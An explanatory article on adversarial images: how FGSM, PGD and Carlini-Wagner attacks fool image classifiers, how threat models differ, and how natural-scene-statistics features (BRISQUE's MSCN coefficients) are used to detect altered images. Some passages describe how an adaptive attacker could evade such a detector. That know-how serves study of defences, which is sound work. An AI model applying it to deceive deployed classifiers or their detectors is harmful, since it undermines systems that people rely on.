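# Detecting adversarial images with natural scene statistics and restoring them with block-matching denoisers

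## Adversarial images and what an attacker is assumed to know

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. The classifier is usually a neural network that gives each image one label from a fixed list, and the alteration is often too faint for a person to see. In an example from Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, a network labels a photograph of a road sign a stop sign with 99.85% confidence, but labels an altered copy that looks the same a 120 km/h speed limit with 99.91% confidence. In the defence they propose, a detector checks the pixel statistics of each incoming image, and a denoiser cleans the images that the detector flags. How well any such defence performs depends on how far the attacker may change the image and how much the attacker knows,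 so a success rate means little unless both are specified.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction, and that images made against one network often fooled others with different settings or training images. This second property, transferability, lets an attacker work without access to the target network. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from essentially the same definition.

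### A wrong label within a budget

To a computer an image is a long list of numbers. A colour image of height H and width W has H × W × 3 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Image files usually store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale them to the range 0 to 1. Write x for the clean image, x′ for the altered one and f for the classifier. Kherchouche and colleagues call x′ adversarial when

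f(x′) ≠ f(x) and d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where d measures the distance between the two images and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest distance the attacker may use.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compare the new label with the correct one instead of with the classifier's earlier answer. The two definitions differ whenever the classifier mislabels the clean image. Under Carlini and Wagner's definition, the attacker then succeeds without changing the image. They point out that this happens for a fifth of the images if the classifier is 80% accurate and the attacker may choose the easiest target.

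For the distance d, most work uses a norm of the difference δ = x′ − x. Three norms recur:

- L1 adds up the absolute changes: |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- L∞ is the largest single change: max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|).

The choice of norm affects which of two changes counts as smaller. Shifting all 3,072 numbers in a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of about 0.031, an L2 distance of 1.74 and an L1 distance of 96. Changing just one number from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under all three norms. The one-number change is therefore smaller by L1 and L2, but about 32 times larger by L∞. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel, but each only slightly. FGSM and PGD, two of the attacks described below, most often use this budget. Carlini and Wagner caution that no norm perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

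Papers also differ in the scale they use. They may print a budget of 8/255, which is about 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, as 8, 8/255 or 0.03. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review that also tests eight detectors, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) use both conventions. They list attacks at budgets of 8, 16 and 32, and train one of the detectors on attacks at 0.03125, 0.0625 and 0.125, which are almost exactly the same sizes. Some networks rescale their input to another range. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attack the GoogLeNet network with ε = 0.007, which they equate with the smallest step of an 8-bit image after that network's conversion. On the 0 to 1 scale, the same step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Whatever the scale, the altered values must stay within the valid range, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern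 Machine Learning* (2019) describes the usual remedy of clipping any value that falls outside it.

Such small changes have an effect because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and his co-authors explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With ε = 0.03, weights of size 0.1 and 3,072 values, the total rises by about 9.2. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels itself out. If each value moves up or down by 0.03 at random, with equal probability, the total typically shifts by only about 0.17. Goodfellow and his co-authors hypothesized that deep networks are linear enough for the same argument to apply, and their main support for this is that an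 attack based on it works and needs little computation.

An attacker may want one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted attack). Targeted attacks are harder and, as Aldahdooh and colleagues note, tend to need larger changes. An attacker can make a targeted method untargeted by trying every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original image.

### Three attacks

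The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the cheap attack in question. When engineers train a network, they compute a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label, and then use derivatives of that loss to adjust the weights. FGSM leaves the weights alone and takes the derivatives with respect to the pixels:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

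L is the loss, θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction of change that raises the loss, and the sign function keeps only that direction. Before any clipping, every value with a non-zero gradient therefore moves up or down by the full ε. The attack requires only one gradient computation. Carlini and Wagner stress that it was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works. Because the attack uses the gradient at x for the whole distance ε, a single step can fail where the loss surface bends.

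Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks at the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as a way of searching for the highest loss within a set of allowed perturbations. With xᵗ for the image after t steps and α for the step size, each round computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

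where Π is the projection: it returns any image that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside. For an L∞ budget this amounts to clipping each value separately. Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. Three steps in the same direction take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, and the projection puts it back at 0.53, although a later gradient may still send it down again. The attack often starts from a random point within the budget, and a careful attacker repeats it from several. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from each of two datasets and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture from this that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. The conjecture is about attackers who have useful gradients of the thing they are attacking, a condition that matters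 once a defender puts other processing in front of the classifier.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) turns the problem around. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and push the loss as high as they can. CW fixes the wrong label t that it wants and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1,

g(x′) = max( [largest Z(x′)ᵢ over all i ≠ t] − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

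Z(x′) holds the logits, the raw scores that the network computes for each label before the softmax converts them into probabilities. The bracketed term is positive while some other label has a higher logit than t, and negative once t has the highest. The confidence, κ, sets how large a lead the attack tries to give t. With κ = 0, any lead is enough. Kherchouche and colleagues use κ = 20 and κ = 50. At 20, the attack tries to raise the logit of t to 20 above the next highest, which would make t roughly 485 million times as probable as its nearest rival. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe Z as the softmax output, but this must be a slip, since probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The constant c balances the two goals, and the attacker finds it by repeated trial. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1 without clipping, the attack writes the image as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies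 in that range, and searches over w.

CW in this form has no ε, so the search determines the size of the change. A higher κ generally makes the change larger, and a result at κ = 20 is not directly comparable to a PGD result at ε = 0.03. High-confidence adversarial images, made with a higher κ, are also more likely to fool networks other than the one they were made on. Carlini and Wagner proposed using this to test a defense, by making high-confidence images on an unprotected network and checking whether they also fool the protected one.

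### The images

Kherchouche and colleagues run these attacks on three standard collections of small images.

| Dataset | Contents | Image size | Values per image | L∞ budget in the FGSM and PGD comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 grayscale handwritten digits, 0 to 9 | 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.3 (about 77/255) |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.03 (about 8/255) |
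| Tiny-ImageNet | Colour pictures in 200 classes, with 500 training, 50 validation and 50 test images in each | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.03 (about 8/255) |

The MNIST budget is ten times each of the other two. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that large changes are tolerable there because each pixel effectively represents ink or no ink, and people can still read digits whose pixels have shifted far towards mid-grey. On a colour photograph, a change of 0.3 to every value would be obvious.

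Without any attack, the classifiers that Kherchouche and colleagues defend are 99.4% accurate on MNIST, 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 69.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. Even if a defence restored the classifier's original answer for every attacked image, about three in ten Tiny-ImageNet images would still be misclassified.

### Detecting and restoring

Without changing the classifier, a defender can detect adversarial images or restore them. Detecting means deciding whether an incoming image is adversarial, so that the system can reject it or raise a warning. Restoring means changing the image into an x̃ that the classifier labels the same way as the clean image x, so that f(x̃) = f(x). Aldahdooh and colleagues use "defense" only for methods that recover the right label, not for detectors, whereas Kherchouche and colleagues use it for their detector and denoiser together.

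The usual measure of restoration is the classifier's accuracy on attacked images after treatment. Detectors are measured by the detection rate, which is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful attacks in the detection rate. For example, if 800 of 1,000 altered images fool the classifier and the detector flags 760 of those 800, the detection rate is 95%. Kherchouche and colleagues likewise select only images that fooled the classifier when they test their detector.

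Neither number reflects how rare attacks are. Kherchouche and colleagues test their detector on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, as is common, but a deployed system may see very few attacks. Suppose one image in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of adversarial images with a false positive rate of 2%. Among 100,000 images, it flags 95 of the 100 adversarial ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones, so about 95% of its flags are false alarms. That could make a system that rejects every flagged image unusable. False alarms matter less if the system denoises flagged images and classifies them anyway, because the only harm is whatever denoising does to a clean image.

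Most detectors give each image a score and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. An AUC of 1 means some threshold separates adversarial from clean images perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC also equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Because it averages over thresholds nobody would use, it cannot replace the detection and false positive rates at the threshold actually used.

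### What the attacker knows

How much an attacker knows about the classifier is independent of how much they know about the defence. An attacker may have a complete copy of a public network without knowing that its operator screens incoming images, or may have read a paper about the screening method but have no access to the network.

Kherchouche and colleagues define three threat models based on what the attacker knows about the classifier and the defence. A white-box attacker has full access to both, including the classifier's architecture and weights. A gray-box attacker has the same access to the classifier but is unaware of the defence. A black-box attacker has no access to the classifier's architecture or weights and sees only its output for a given image, either the label or the confidence score. The definition does not specify what this attacker knows about the defence. In their black-box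 experiments, they train substitute networks, run FGSM, PGD and CW against those, and rely on the resulting images to transfer to the target, so the attack does not need to query it.

The review by Aldahdooh and colleagues came out in the same year as the Kherchouche paper and shares two of its authors, Hamidouche and Fezza, but it uses the labels differently. In the review, white-box, gray-box and black-box describe only what the attacker knows about the classifier. A gray-box attacker knows the training data but not the architecture, and so builds a substitute. The review grades knowledge of the detector separately. An attacker with zero knowledge doesn't know the detector exists. One with limited knowledge knows the detector's type and features but not its architecture or training data, and has to estimate how it behaves. One with perfect knowledge knows all of these details.

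| What the attacker has | Label in Kherchouche and colleagues | Label in Aldahdooh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's weights and full details of the defence | White-box | White-box, perfect knowledge |
| The classifier's weights, nothing about the defence | Gray-box | White-box, zero knowledge |
| The training data and a substitute network, nothing about the defence | Black-box, as tested | Gray-box, zero knowledge |
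| The classifier's outputs only, nothing about the defence | Black-box | Black-box, zero knowledge |

The two papers' labels differ by one step in the middle two rows, so a reader who applies the Kherchouche definitions to the review will overestimate what the attacker knows. For example, a detector test that the review calls white-box is only gray-box by the Kherchouche definition. All the review's main experiments, including those under the heading of white-box attacks, assume that the attacker knows nothing about the detectors.

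The Kherchouche paper departs from its own definition when it discusses the detector alone. It describes FGSM, PGD and CW as white-box attacks but reports no step in which they use the detector, so by its earlier definition they would be gray-box. Mądry and colleagues write "black box/transfer" for an attacker who may know the training data and the rough architecture, which is close to what Aldahdooh and colleagues call gray-box. For Carlini and Wagner, white-box means complete access to a neural network. They do not consider a separate defence, because the defence they study is a way of training the network itself. They call full access a conservative and realistic assumption because an attacker without it can train a substitute and transfer the attack.

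An attack can be white-box towards the classifier and blind to the detector. For example, an operator might run a CIFAR-10 classifier with public weights and put a detector in front of it that outsiders don't know about. The attacker downloads the weights and runs 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.03 on a picture of a horse, using the exact gradient of the classifier's loss at every step. The downloaded copy now classifies the image as "deer", and the attacker submits it. Because the loss contained only the classifier, the attacker did nothing to hide any trace the perturbation leaves in the pixel statistics. If the detector catches the image, that is evidence that ordinary PGD leaves a detectable trace. An attacker who knew of the detector could add its score to the loss and search for an image that fools both (an adaptive attack), and a high detection rate against the first attacker is very little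 evidence of how well the detector would do against the second.

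## Natural scene statistics and how they are measured

The pixel statistics that the Kherchouche detector checks come from vision research. Photographs of scenes as different as a forest and a kitchen share certain regularities in their pixel values, which researchers call natural scene statistics (NSS). The most important one here is that if you subtract from each pixel the average brightness around it, then divide by the contrast around it, the results for an undistorted photograph closely follow a bell curve. Blur, noise and compression distort that curve. *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain* (Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik, 2012) uses this to measure image quality, and Kherchouche and colleagues reuse its features to detect attacks.

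### From woodland photographs to a bell curve

Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, analysed 70 photographs of a wood in New Jersey, 45 wide-angle and 25 taken with a longer lens. He expressed each pixel as the logarithm of its brightness relative to a background level for the image, then applied small filters. One filter covers a 2 × 2 square and gives zero wherever the image is uniform. Its outputs had long tails, so very large values were much more common than in a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, report that almost any local linear filter that gives zero for uniform brightness produces such tails. Gupta, Moorthy and colleagues describe much the same pattern for wavelet filters, whose outputs roughly follow a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

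Ruderman explained the tails by analogy with music. A recording has loud and quiet passages, and a histogram of the whole piece mixes them. Suppose the filter outputs in a photograph are Gaussian within each area, with half coming from smooth areas with a standard deviation of 1 and half from textured areas with a standard deviation of 5. The mixture has a standard deviation of 3.6, and about 1.5% of it lies more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% for a single Gaussian. Dividing each value by the standard deviation of its own area removes the excess.

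Ruderman tried this on the woodland images by subtracting from each pixel the mean of the square block around it and dividing the difference by the block's standard deviation. The normalized values came closest to a Gaussian distribution with blocks of 5 × 5 pixels, although he notes that the match is not exact. The procedure also worked on brightness values without the logarithm. The normalized photographs looked almost like noise, apart from a few leftover object outlines. Ruderman also noted that the procedure resembles contrast gain control, a mechanism in the visual cortex that adjusts neurons' responses according to the surrounding contrast.

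### The MSCN coefficient

Mittal and colleagues replaced the square block with a window that gives nearby pixels more weight. They call the results mean subtracted contrast normalized (MSCN) coefficients. For the pixel in row i and column j of a brightness image I, the coefficient is

Î(i, j) = [I(i, j) − μ(i, j)] / [σ(i, j) + C],

where

μ(i, j) = Σ w(k, l) · I(i + k, j + l),

σ(i, j) = √( Σ w(k, l) · [I(i + k, j + l) − μ(i, j)]² ).

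Both sums run over k and l from −3 to 3, a 7 × 7 pixel window. The weights w follow a two-dimensional Gaussian and add up to 1. The window reaches three standard deviations from its centre, so one standard deviation is about one pixel. The centre pixel has about 16% of the weight, each of its four direct neighbours has just under 10%, and the corners have almost none. The constant C, which Mittal and colleagues set to 1, prevents division by zero in uniform areas such as a plain sky.

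A smaller window makes the arithmetic easy to follow by hand. Take a 3 × 3 window with weights of 4/16 at the centre, 2/16 at the sides and 1/16 at the corners, and apply it to this patch of an image with values from 0 to 255:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 100 | 104 | 108 | 106 |
| Row 2 | 96 | 112 | 104 | 118 |
| Row 3 | 100 | 104 | 92 | 106 |

For the pixel with value 112, the window covers columns 1 to 3.

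1. The corners add up to 400. The sides add up to 408, which counts double as 816, and the centre counts four times as 448. The local mean is (400 + 816 + 448) / 16 = 104.
2. The squared differences from 104, with the same weights, add up to 192 + 128 + 256 = 576. Dividing by 16 gives 36, so the local deviation is 6.
3. The coefficient is (112 − 104) / (6 + 1) = 1.14.

The pixel to its right has a value of 104, a local mean of 106 and a local deviation of 7, so its coefficient is (104 − 106)/(7 + 1) = −0.25.

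Dividing by σ also limits how large a coefficient can be, because each pixel belongs to its own window and an extreme value raises σ too. With Gaussian weights that have a standard deviation of one pixel, no coefficient can exceed about 2.3 in magnitude. This limit applies to any image and partly explains why the long tails disappear.

### Fitting the generalized Gaussian distribution

A histogram of thousands of coefficients is unwieldy, so BRISQUE, as Mittal and colleagues call their measure, describes it by two numbers. These are the parameters of a generalized Gaussian distribution (GGD) centred on zero:

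f(x) = α / [2β Γ(1/α)] · exp(−(|x|/β)^α), with β = σ √[Γ(1/α) / Γ(3/α)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The variance σ² sets the width of the curve, and the shape parameter α sets its form. The curve is Gaussian at α = 2 and Laplacian at α = 1. Kherchouche and colleagues use the same distribution but write β for the shape parameter. *FOVQA* (2021), a paper on video quality, gives α = 2 as the value for natural images.

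Mittal and colleagues estimate α by moment matching, which means choosing the curve whose averages agree with those of the data. They take the method from Sharifi and Leon-Garcia (1995), in *Estimation of shape parameter for generalized Gaussian distributions*, who proposed it for video signals. As the exchange in Woods, Sharifi and Leon-Garcia (1995), *Comment on "Estimation of shape parameter for generalized Gaussian distribution"*, brought out, Mallat had already published such a method in 1989. It relies on the ratio

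r = (mean of |x|)² / (mean of x²).

Scaling all the coefficients by the same factor does not change r, so r depends only on the shape of their distribution. For a GGD, r equals Γ(2/α)² / [Γ(1/α) Γ(3/α)], which increases with α.

| Shape α | Form of the curve | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Very sharp peak, very long tails | 0.30 |
| 1 | Laplacian | 0.50 |
| 2 | Gaussian | 0.64 |
| 4 | Flattened top, short tails | 0.71 |
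| Very large | Almost uniform between two limits | 0.75 |

A program computes r from the image and looks up the matching α in a finer version of this table. Suppose the coefficients have a mean absolute value of 0.60 and a mean square of 0.64. Then r = 0.36/0.64 = 0.56, and α is about 1.3, between Laplacian and Gaussian. The variance is the mean square, 0.64.

### Products of neighbouring coefficients

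A histogram ignores where the coefficients are in the image. Shuffling them would destroy the picture and leave α and σ² unchanged. Gaussian noise also gives a bell-shaped histogram under this calculation, so the shape alone cannot identify a photograph. Mittal and colleagues therefore multiply each coefficient by one of its neighbours, in four directions:

- horizontal: H(i, j) = Î(i, j) · Î(i, j + 1)
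- vertical: V(i, j) = Î(i, j) · Î(i + 1, j)
- main diagonal: D1(i, j) = Î(i, j) · Î(i + 1, j + 1)
- secondary diagonal: D2(i, j) = Î(i, j) · Î(i + 1, j − 1)

In the patch above, the horizontal product of the two coefficients is 1.14 × (−0.25) = −0.29. A product is positive when both pixels are brighter than their surroundings or both are darker, and negative when one is brighter and the other darker. If neighbouring coefficients tend to have the same sign, the histogram of products has more weight on the positive side.

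For perfectly Gaussian coefficients there is an exact formula for the distribution of the products, with the correlation between neighbours as its only parameter. Mittal and colleagues found that it fits distorted images poorly, and it is infinite at zero. They use an asymmetric generalized Gaussian distribution (AGGD) instead, which has separate widths to the left and right of zero:

f(x) = ν / [(βₗ + βᵣ) Γ(1/ν)] · exp(−(|x|/βₗ)^ν) for x < 0,

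with βᵣ in place of βₗ inside the exponential for x ≥ 0. Each β follows from its own σ and ν by the same formula as in the GGD.

The fit starts with the mean square of the negative products, which gives the left variance σₗ², and that of the positive products, which gives the right variance σᵣ². The shape ν comes from the ratio r again, after a correction for the asymmetry. With γ = σₗ/σᵣ, the program multiplies r by (γ³ + 1)(γ + 1)/(γ² + 1)² and looks up the result in the same table. If the left side is half as wide as the right, this raises r by 8%. The fourth parameter is the mean of the fitted distribution,

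η = (βᵣ − βₗ) Γ(2/ν) / Γ(1/ν).

The GGD contributes two features, and the AGGD contributes four in each of four directions, which makes 2 + 4 × 4 = 18. Only 14 of these can vary independently, because η can be computed from the other three parameters in its direction. Mittal and colleagues compute the 18 features at full size and at half resolution, which gives 36. Kherchouche and colleagues use only the 18 at full size.

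### What ordinary damage does to the features

Quality scores are usually computed by comparing a damaged image with the original, but BRISQUE (blind/referenceless image spatial quality evaluator) needs only the damaged image. Mittal and colleagues trained a support vector machine to turn the 36 features into a score that matches human ratings. They used their laboratory's database of 779 distorted versions of 29 photographs, training on 80% of it and testing on the rest, with no scene in both parts. Over 1,000 random splits, the median rank correlation between the scores and the human ratings was 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order. Among standard measures that need the original, PSNR reached 0.86, SSIM 0.91, and a multi-scale version of SSIM 0.95.

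**Blur** makes the histogram of MSCN coefficients more Laplacian, so α falls. One reason is that blurring turns texture into gentle slopes. On an even slope, the brighter pixels on one side of the window balance the darker ones on the other, so the central pixel equals its local mean and its coefficient is zero. More coefficients are therefore close to zero, while those near the remaining edges stay large. Neighbouring pixels also become more alike, which should shift the products of neighbouring coefficients towards positive values.

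**White noise** adds a random amount to every pixel and has the opposite effect, making the tails lighter. It fills smooth areas with fluctuations, so the texture is more even across the whole image. Because each pixel's noise is independent, it should also weaken any correlation between neighbouring pixels. Mittal and colleagues found that α and σ² alone separated noisy images very clearly from undamaged ones.

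JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, encodes each one separately and discards faint detail. Strong compression can leave a smooth block flat, with coefficients of zero inside it and a visible step at its border. The flat interiors should sharpen the peak of the histogram, much as blur does. The steps run horizontally and vertically, so they should also affect the relations between neighbouring coefficients. Test results are consistent with this account. The rank correlation with human ratings of JPEG images was 0.86 with only the two GGD features at each scale and 0.95 with only the product features. For white noise, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.96 and 0.98.

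The features also indicate the type of distortion. A classifier trained on them identified which of five distortions was present in 100% of the noisy images, 96.7% of the blurred ones and 88.9% of the JPEG ones. It did worst on JPEG 2000 compression and simulated packet loss, which it often confused with each other. The packet-loss images had first been compressed with JPEG 2000.

It is less certain how well the learned scores carry over to other collections. When Mittal and colleagues trained BRISQUE on their own database and tested it on TID2008, the correlation for white noise fell from 0.98 to 0.83, although the overall correlation was still 0.90. They tested only types of damage that were in the training data. Researchers still use BRISQUE. For example, Sidorov and Hadar (2026), in *Learning QoE from Packet-Level Measurements in Encrypted Video Conferencing Traffic*, train a network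 to predict the BRISQUE score of an encrypted video call from the sizes of its data packets.

### Digits and the small constant

Mittal and colleagues define a natural image as one captured by an optical camera and not artificially processed on a computer. They show that the coefficients of an artificial image in TID2008 do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and they excluded that image from their test. By this definition, the handwritten digits of MNIST are not natural images. Strictly speaking, neither are the pictures in CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which are mostly photographs shrunk by software. There is some reason to expect these shrunken photographs to keep the statistical regularities of natural images, because when Ruderman averaged his images over blocks of up to 32 × 32 pixels, the rescaled brightness histograms had the same shape at every size.

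MNIST has no such support, because most of each image is blank background. Where the whole window is blank, I − μ and σ are both zero, so the coefficient is zero whatever the value of C. Suppose half the coefficients of a digit are zero and the other half follow a Gaussian. The zeros halve the ratio r to 0.32, and the fit gives a shape of about 0.53. An undamaged digit would then be much further from α = 2 than a photograph with Laplacian coefficients. A detector can still learn what clean digits look like and flag departures, but its baseline is specific to MNIST and has little to do with natural scenes.

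The constant C matters when an otherwise blank area contains any variation. An example is a single pixel one grey level brighter than a uniform background, with the 3 × 3 weights from the worked patch. On the scale from 0 to 255 with C = 1, the pixel's coefficient is 0.75/(0.43 + 1) = 0.52. On the scale from 0 to 1, the difference in brightness is 1/255, and the coefficient falls to 0.003 if C is still 1. If C is negligibly small, the coefficient is 1.73, and it would be the same if the pixel were 100 grey levels brighter than the background.

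Kherchouche and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 1 and describe their constant C only as "tiny", so anyone who rebuilds the detector has to choose a value, and the features depend heavily on that choice. With a tiny C, the faintest disturbance of a blank background can produce coefficients as large as those from a bold pen stroke. Copying C = 1 from BRISQUE without changing the scale would have the opposite effect. On the 0 to 1 scale σ can never exceed 0.5, so the denominator would stay between 1 and 1.5, and dividing by it would barely adjust for contrast. The coefficient of 1.14 in the worked patch would shrink to 0.03. The result would be close to subtracting the local mean, which is the kind of linear filter that gave Ruderman long tails. A classifier trained on such values might still separate clean images from altered ones, but the near-Gaussian finding would not be the reason.

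Other image measures have the same problem. Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2024) point out in *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation* that most quality measures were designed for pixel values that are whole numbers from 0 to 255. SSIM also contains stabilizing constants. If a user sets them for too wide a range of values, they dominate the formula and push the score towards 1, its value for identical images.

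### Small images

Mittal and colleagues timed BRISQUE on a 512 × 768-pixel image, which yields 393,216 coefficients. A CIFAR-10 image yields 1,024, because the calculation uses one brightness value per pixel rather than three colour values. With so few coefficients, chance alone noticeably changes the estimate of α. If the coefficients were independent draws from a Gaussian, moment matching would return α = 2 with the following typical errors.

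| Image | Coefficients | Standard error of α | Share of windows that cross the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.17 | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 0.15 | 34% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 0.07 | 18% |
| Photograph, 512 × 768 | 393,216 | Under 0.01 | 2% |

Real coefficients are not fully independent, so the true errors are probably larger. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a shift in α from 2.0 to 1.9 could easily be chance, while on a full-size photograph it would be a strong signal. Differences between scenes add further variation among clean images of any size. A detector can partly make up for this by combining all 18 features, although they come from the same few pixels and their errors are related.

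Another problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that the 7 × 7 window extends past the last pixel near the edge of an image, so the program has to fill in the missing values, for example by repeating the edge pixels or inserting zeros. This hardly matters in a large photograph, but it affects a third of the coefficients in a CIFAR-10 picture, although the outermost pixels of the window carry little weight.

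Maximum likelihood is an alternative to moment matching for fitting a GGD. It picks the parameters that make the observed values most probable. With small samples, such parameters may not exist, and *On the Modeling of Small Sample Distributions with Generalized Gaussian Density* derives the exact condition under which they do.

### AI-generated images

Generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion produce images without a camera. If the statistics of these images differ from those of photographs, a detector trained only on photographs may misjudge them, even when nobody has attacked them.

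Methods for recognizing generated images rely on such differences. *CoDA* (2026) describes a test that adds random noise to an image, rounds the values and maps the changes. The maps are fairly even for photographs, but those for generated images show traces such as blocky patterns in smooth regions. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) compares the texture of 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images for each of five generators, on the hypothesis that generators leave subtle but consistent traces. Of the three papers, *Multi-Feature Fusion Approach for Generative AI Images Detection* (2026) uses the features closest to those described here. It starts from MSCN coefficients, but summarizes them with 72 texture measurements instead of GGD and AGGD fits, and adds a neural network's description of the image's content.

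Some differences between images would hardly change the 18 features. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) compares paintings by people with generated ones, using scattering coefficients, which measure how strongly an image responds to filters of various sizes and directions. The generated paintings had systematically larger responses, and the variation within each image grew roughly in proportion to the average, as if all the responses had been multiplied by a common factor. A change of that kind has little effect on MSCN coefficients. If the contrast doubles everywhere in an image, I − μ and σ both double, so the coefficients stay nearly the same as long as C is small compared with σ. A generated image could therefore differ clearly from human work by one measure and still pass as natural by the 18 features. Whether it does depends on the generator,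 and on whether its traces change the shape of the histogram or only its scale before normalization.

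## The case for detecting attacks from image statistics

A detector that looks for departures from natural scene statistics depends on four claims:

1. Clean images have similar statistics.
2. Adversarial perturbations change those statistics.
3. The change differs from the effects of harmless damage, such as camera noise or compression.
4. Attacks that are missing from the detector's training data cause the same kind of change.

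Kherchouche and colleagues explicitly assume that clean images have regular statistics and that adversarial perturbations alter them. For their approach to work, the detector must also distinguish attacks from harmless damage, because ordinary photographs contain noise, and recognize unfamiliar attacks, because nobody can train a detector on every attack in advance.

There is good evidence that large photographs have similar statistics, since their MSCN coefficients closely follow a bell curve. The detector only needs the clean images in one collection to resemble each other more than they resemble attacked ones, because Kherchouche and colleagues train a separate detector for each dataset. When Aldahdooh and colleagues tested a detector of this type, it wrongly flagged 22% of the clean Tiny-ImageNet pictures but none of the clean MNIST digits. Handwritten digits are not natural images, so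 good results on MNIST are weak evidence about natural scenes.

### How a perturbation affects neighbouring pixels

Suppose that in a smooth part of a photograph, such as a sky, pixel values have a standard deviation of 2 grey levels and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.7. An attacker raises or lowers each pixel by 8 grey levels, choosing each direction independently of the picture and of the other choices.

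Before the attack, the variance is 2² = 4 and the covariance between neighbours is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The attack adds 8² = 64 to the variance but nothing to the covariance, because independent changes cancel out on average. The correlation falls to 2.8/68, or about 0.04. In a textured area such as grass, with a standard deviation of 30 and the same initial correlation, the variance is 900 and the covariance is 630. The same attack lowers the correlation only to 630/964, or about 0.65.

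| Change to each pixel, in grey levels | Correlation in the smooth area | Correlation in the textured area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ±1 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| ±2 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| ±8 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| ±16 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

Large changes in smooth areas are easier to detect than small changes or changes hidden in texture. Contrast normalization helps the detector in smooth areas because dividing by the local deviation gives each pixel of faint sky as much influence on the histogram as a pixel of strongly textured grass. If half of an image is sky, an attack can remove the correlation from half of the products of neighbouring coefficients.

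The figures in the table are for raw pixels. The MSCN calculation subtracts the local mean, which lowers the correlation between neighbours further, to about −0.17 for pure noise. Smooth areas still change much more than textured ones, however.

Real perturbations follow the classifier's gradient, so neighbouring pixels may tend to change in the same direction. If these changes have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation in the smooth area after the ±8 attack is (2.8 + 32)/68, or about 0.51. If they have a correlation of 0.7, the same as the original image, the attack does not change the statistic. An attacker who knows about the detector could exploit this.

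Kherchouche and colleagues plot the MSCN coefficients of one image and of its FGSM, PGD and CW versions to show that real attacks disturb the statistics. The clean image has a roughly Gaussian histogram, while the attacked versions have non-Gaussian histograms, each with a different shape. A single image cannot establish how often this happens, so the claim depends mainly on the detection rates.

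### The detectors from 2018 to 2021

Akhtar, Monteiro and Falk (2018), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Using No-Reference Image Quality Features*, used ten quality measures that do not require an undamaged original for comparison. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they reported promising results for several attacks and for "various additive perturbations". If this means that their method also flags images with ordinary added noise, it detects distortion in general, not just attacks.

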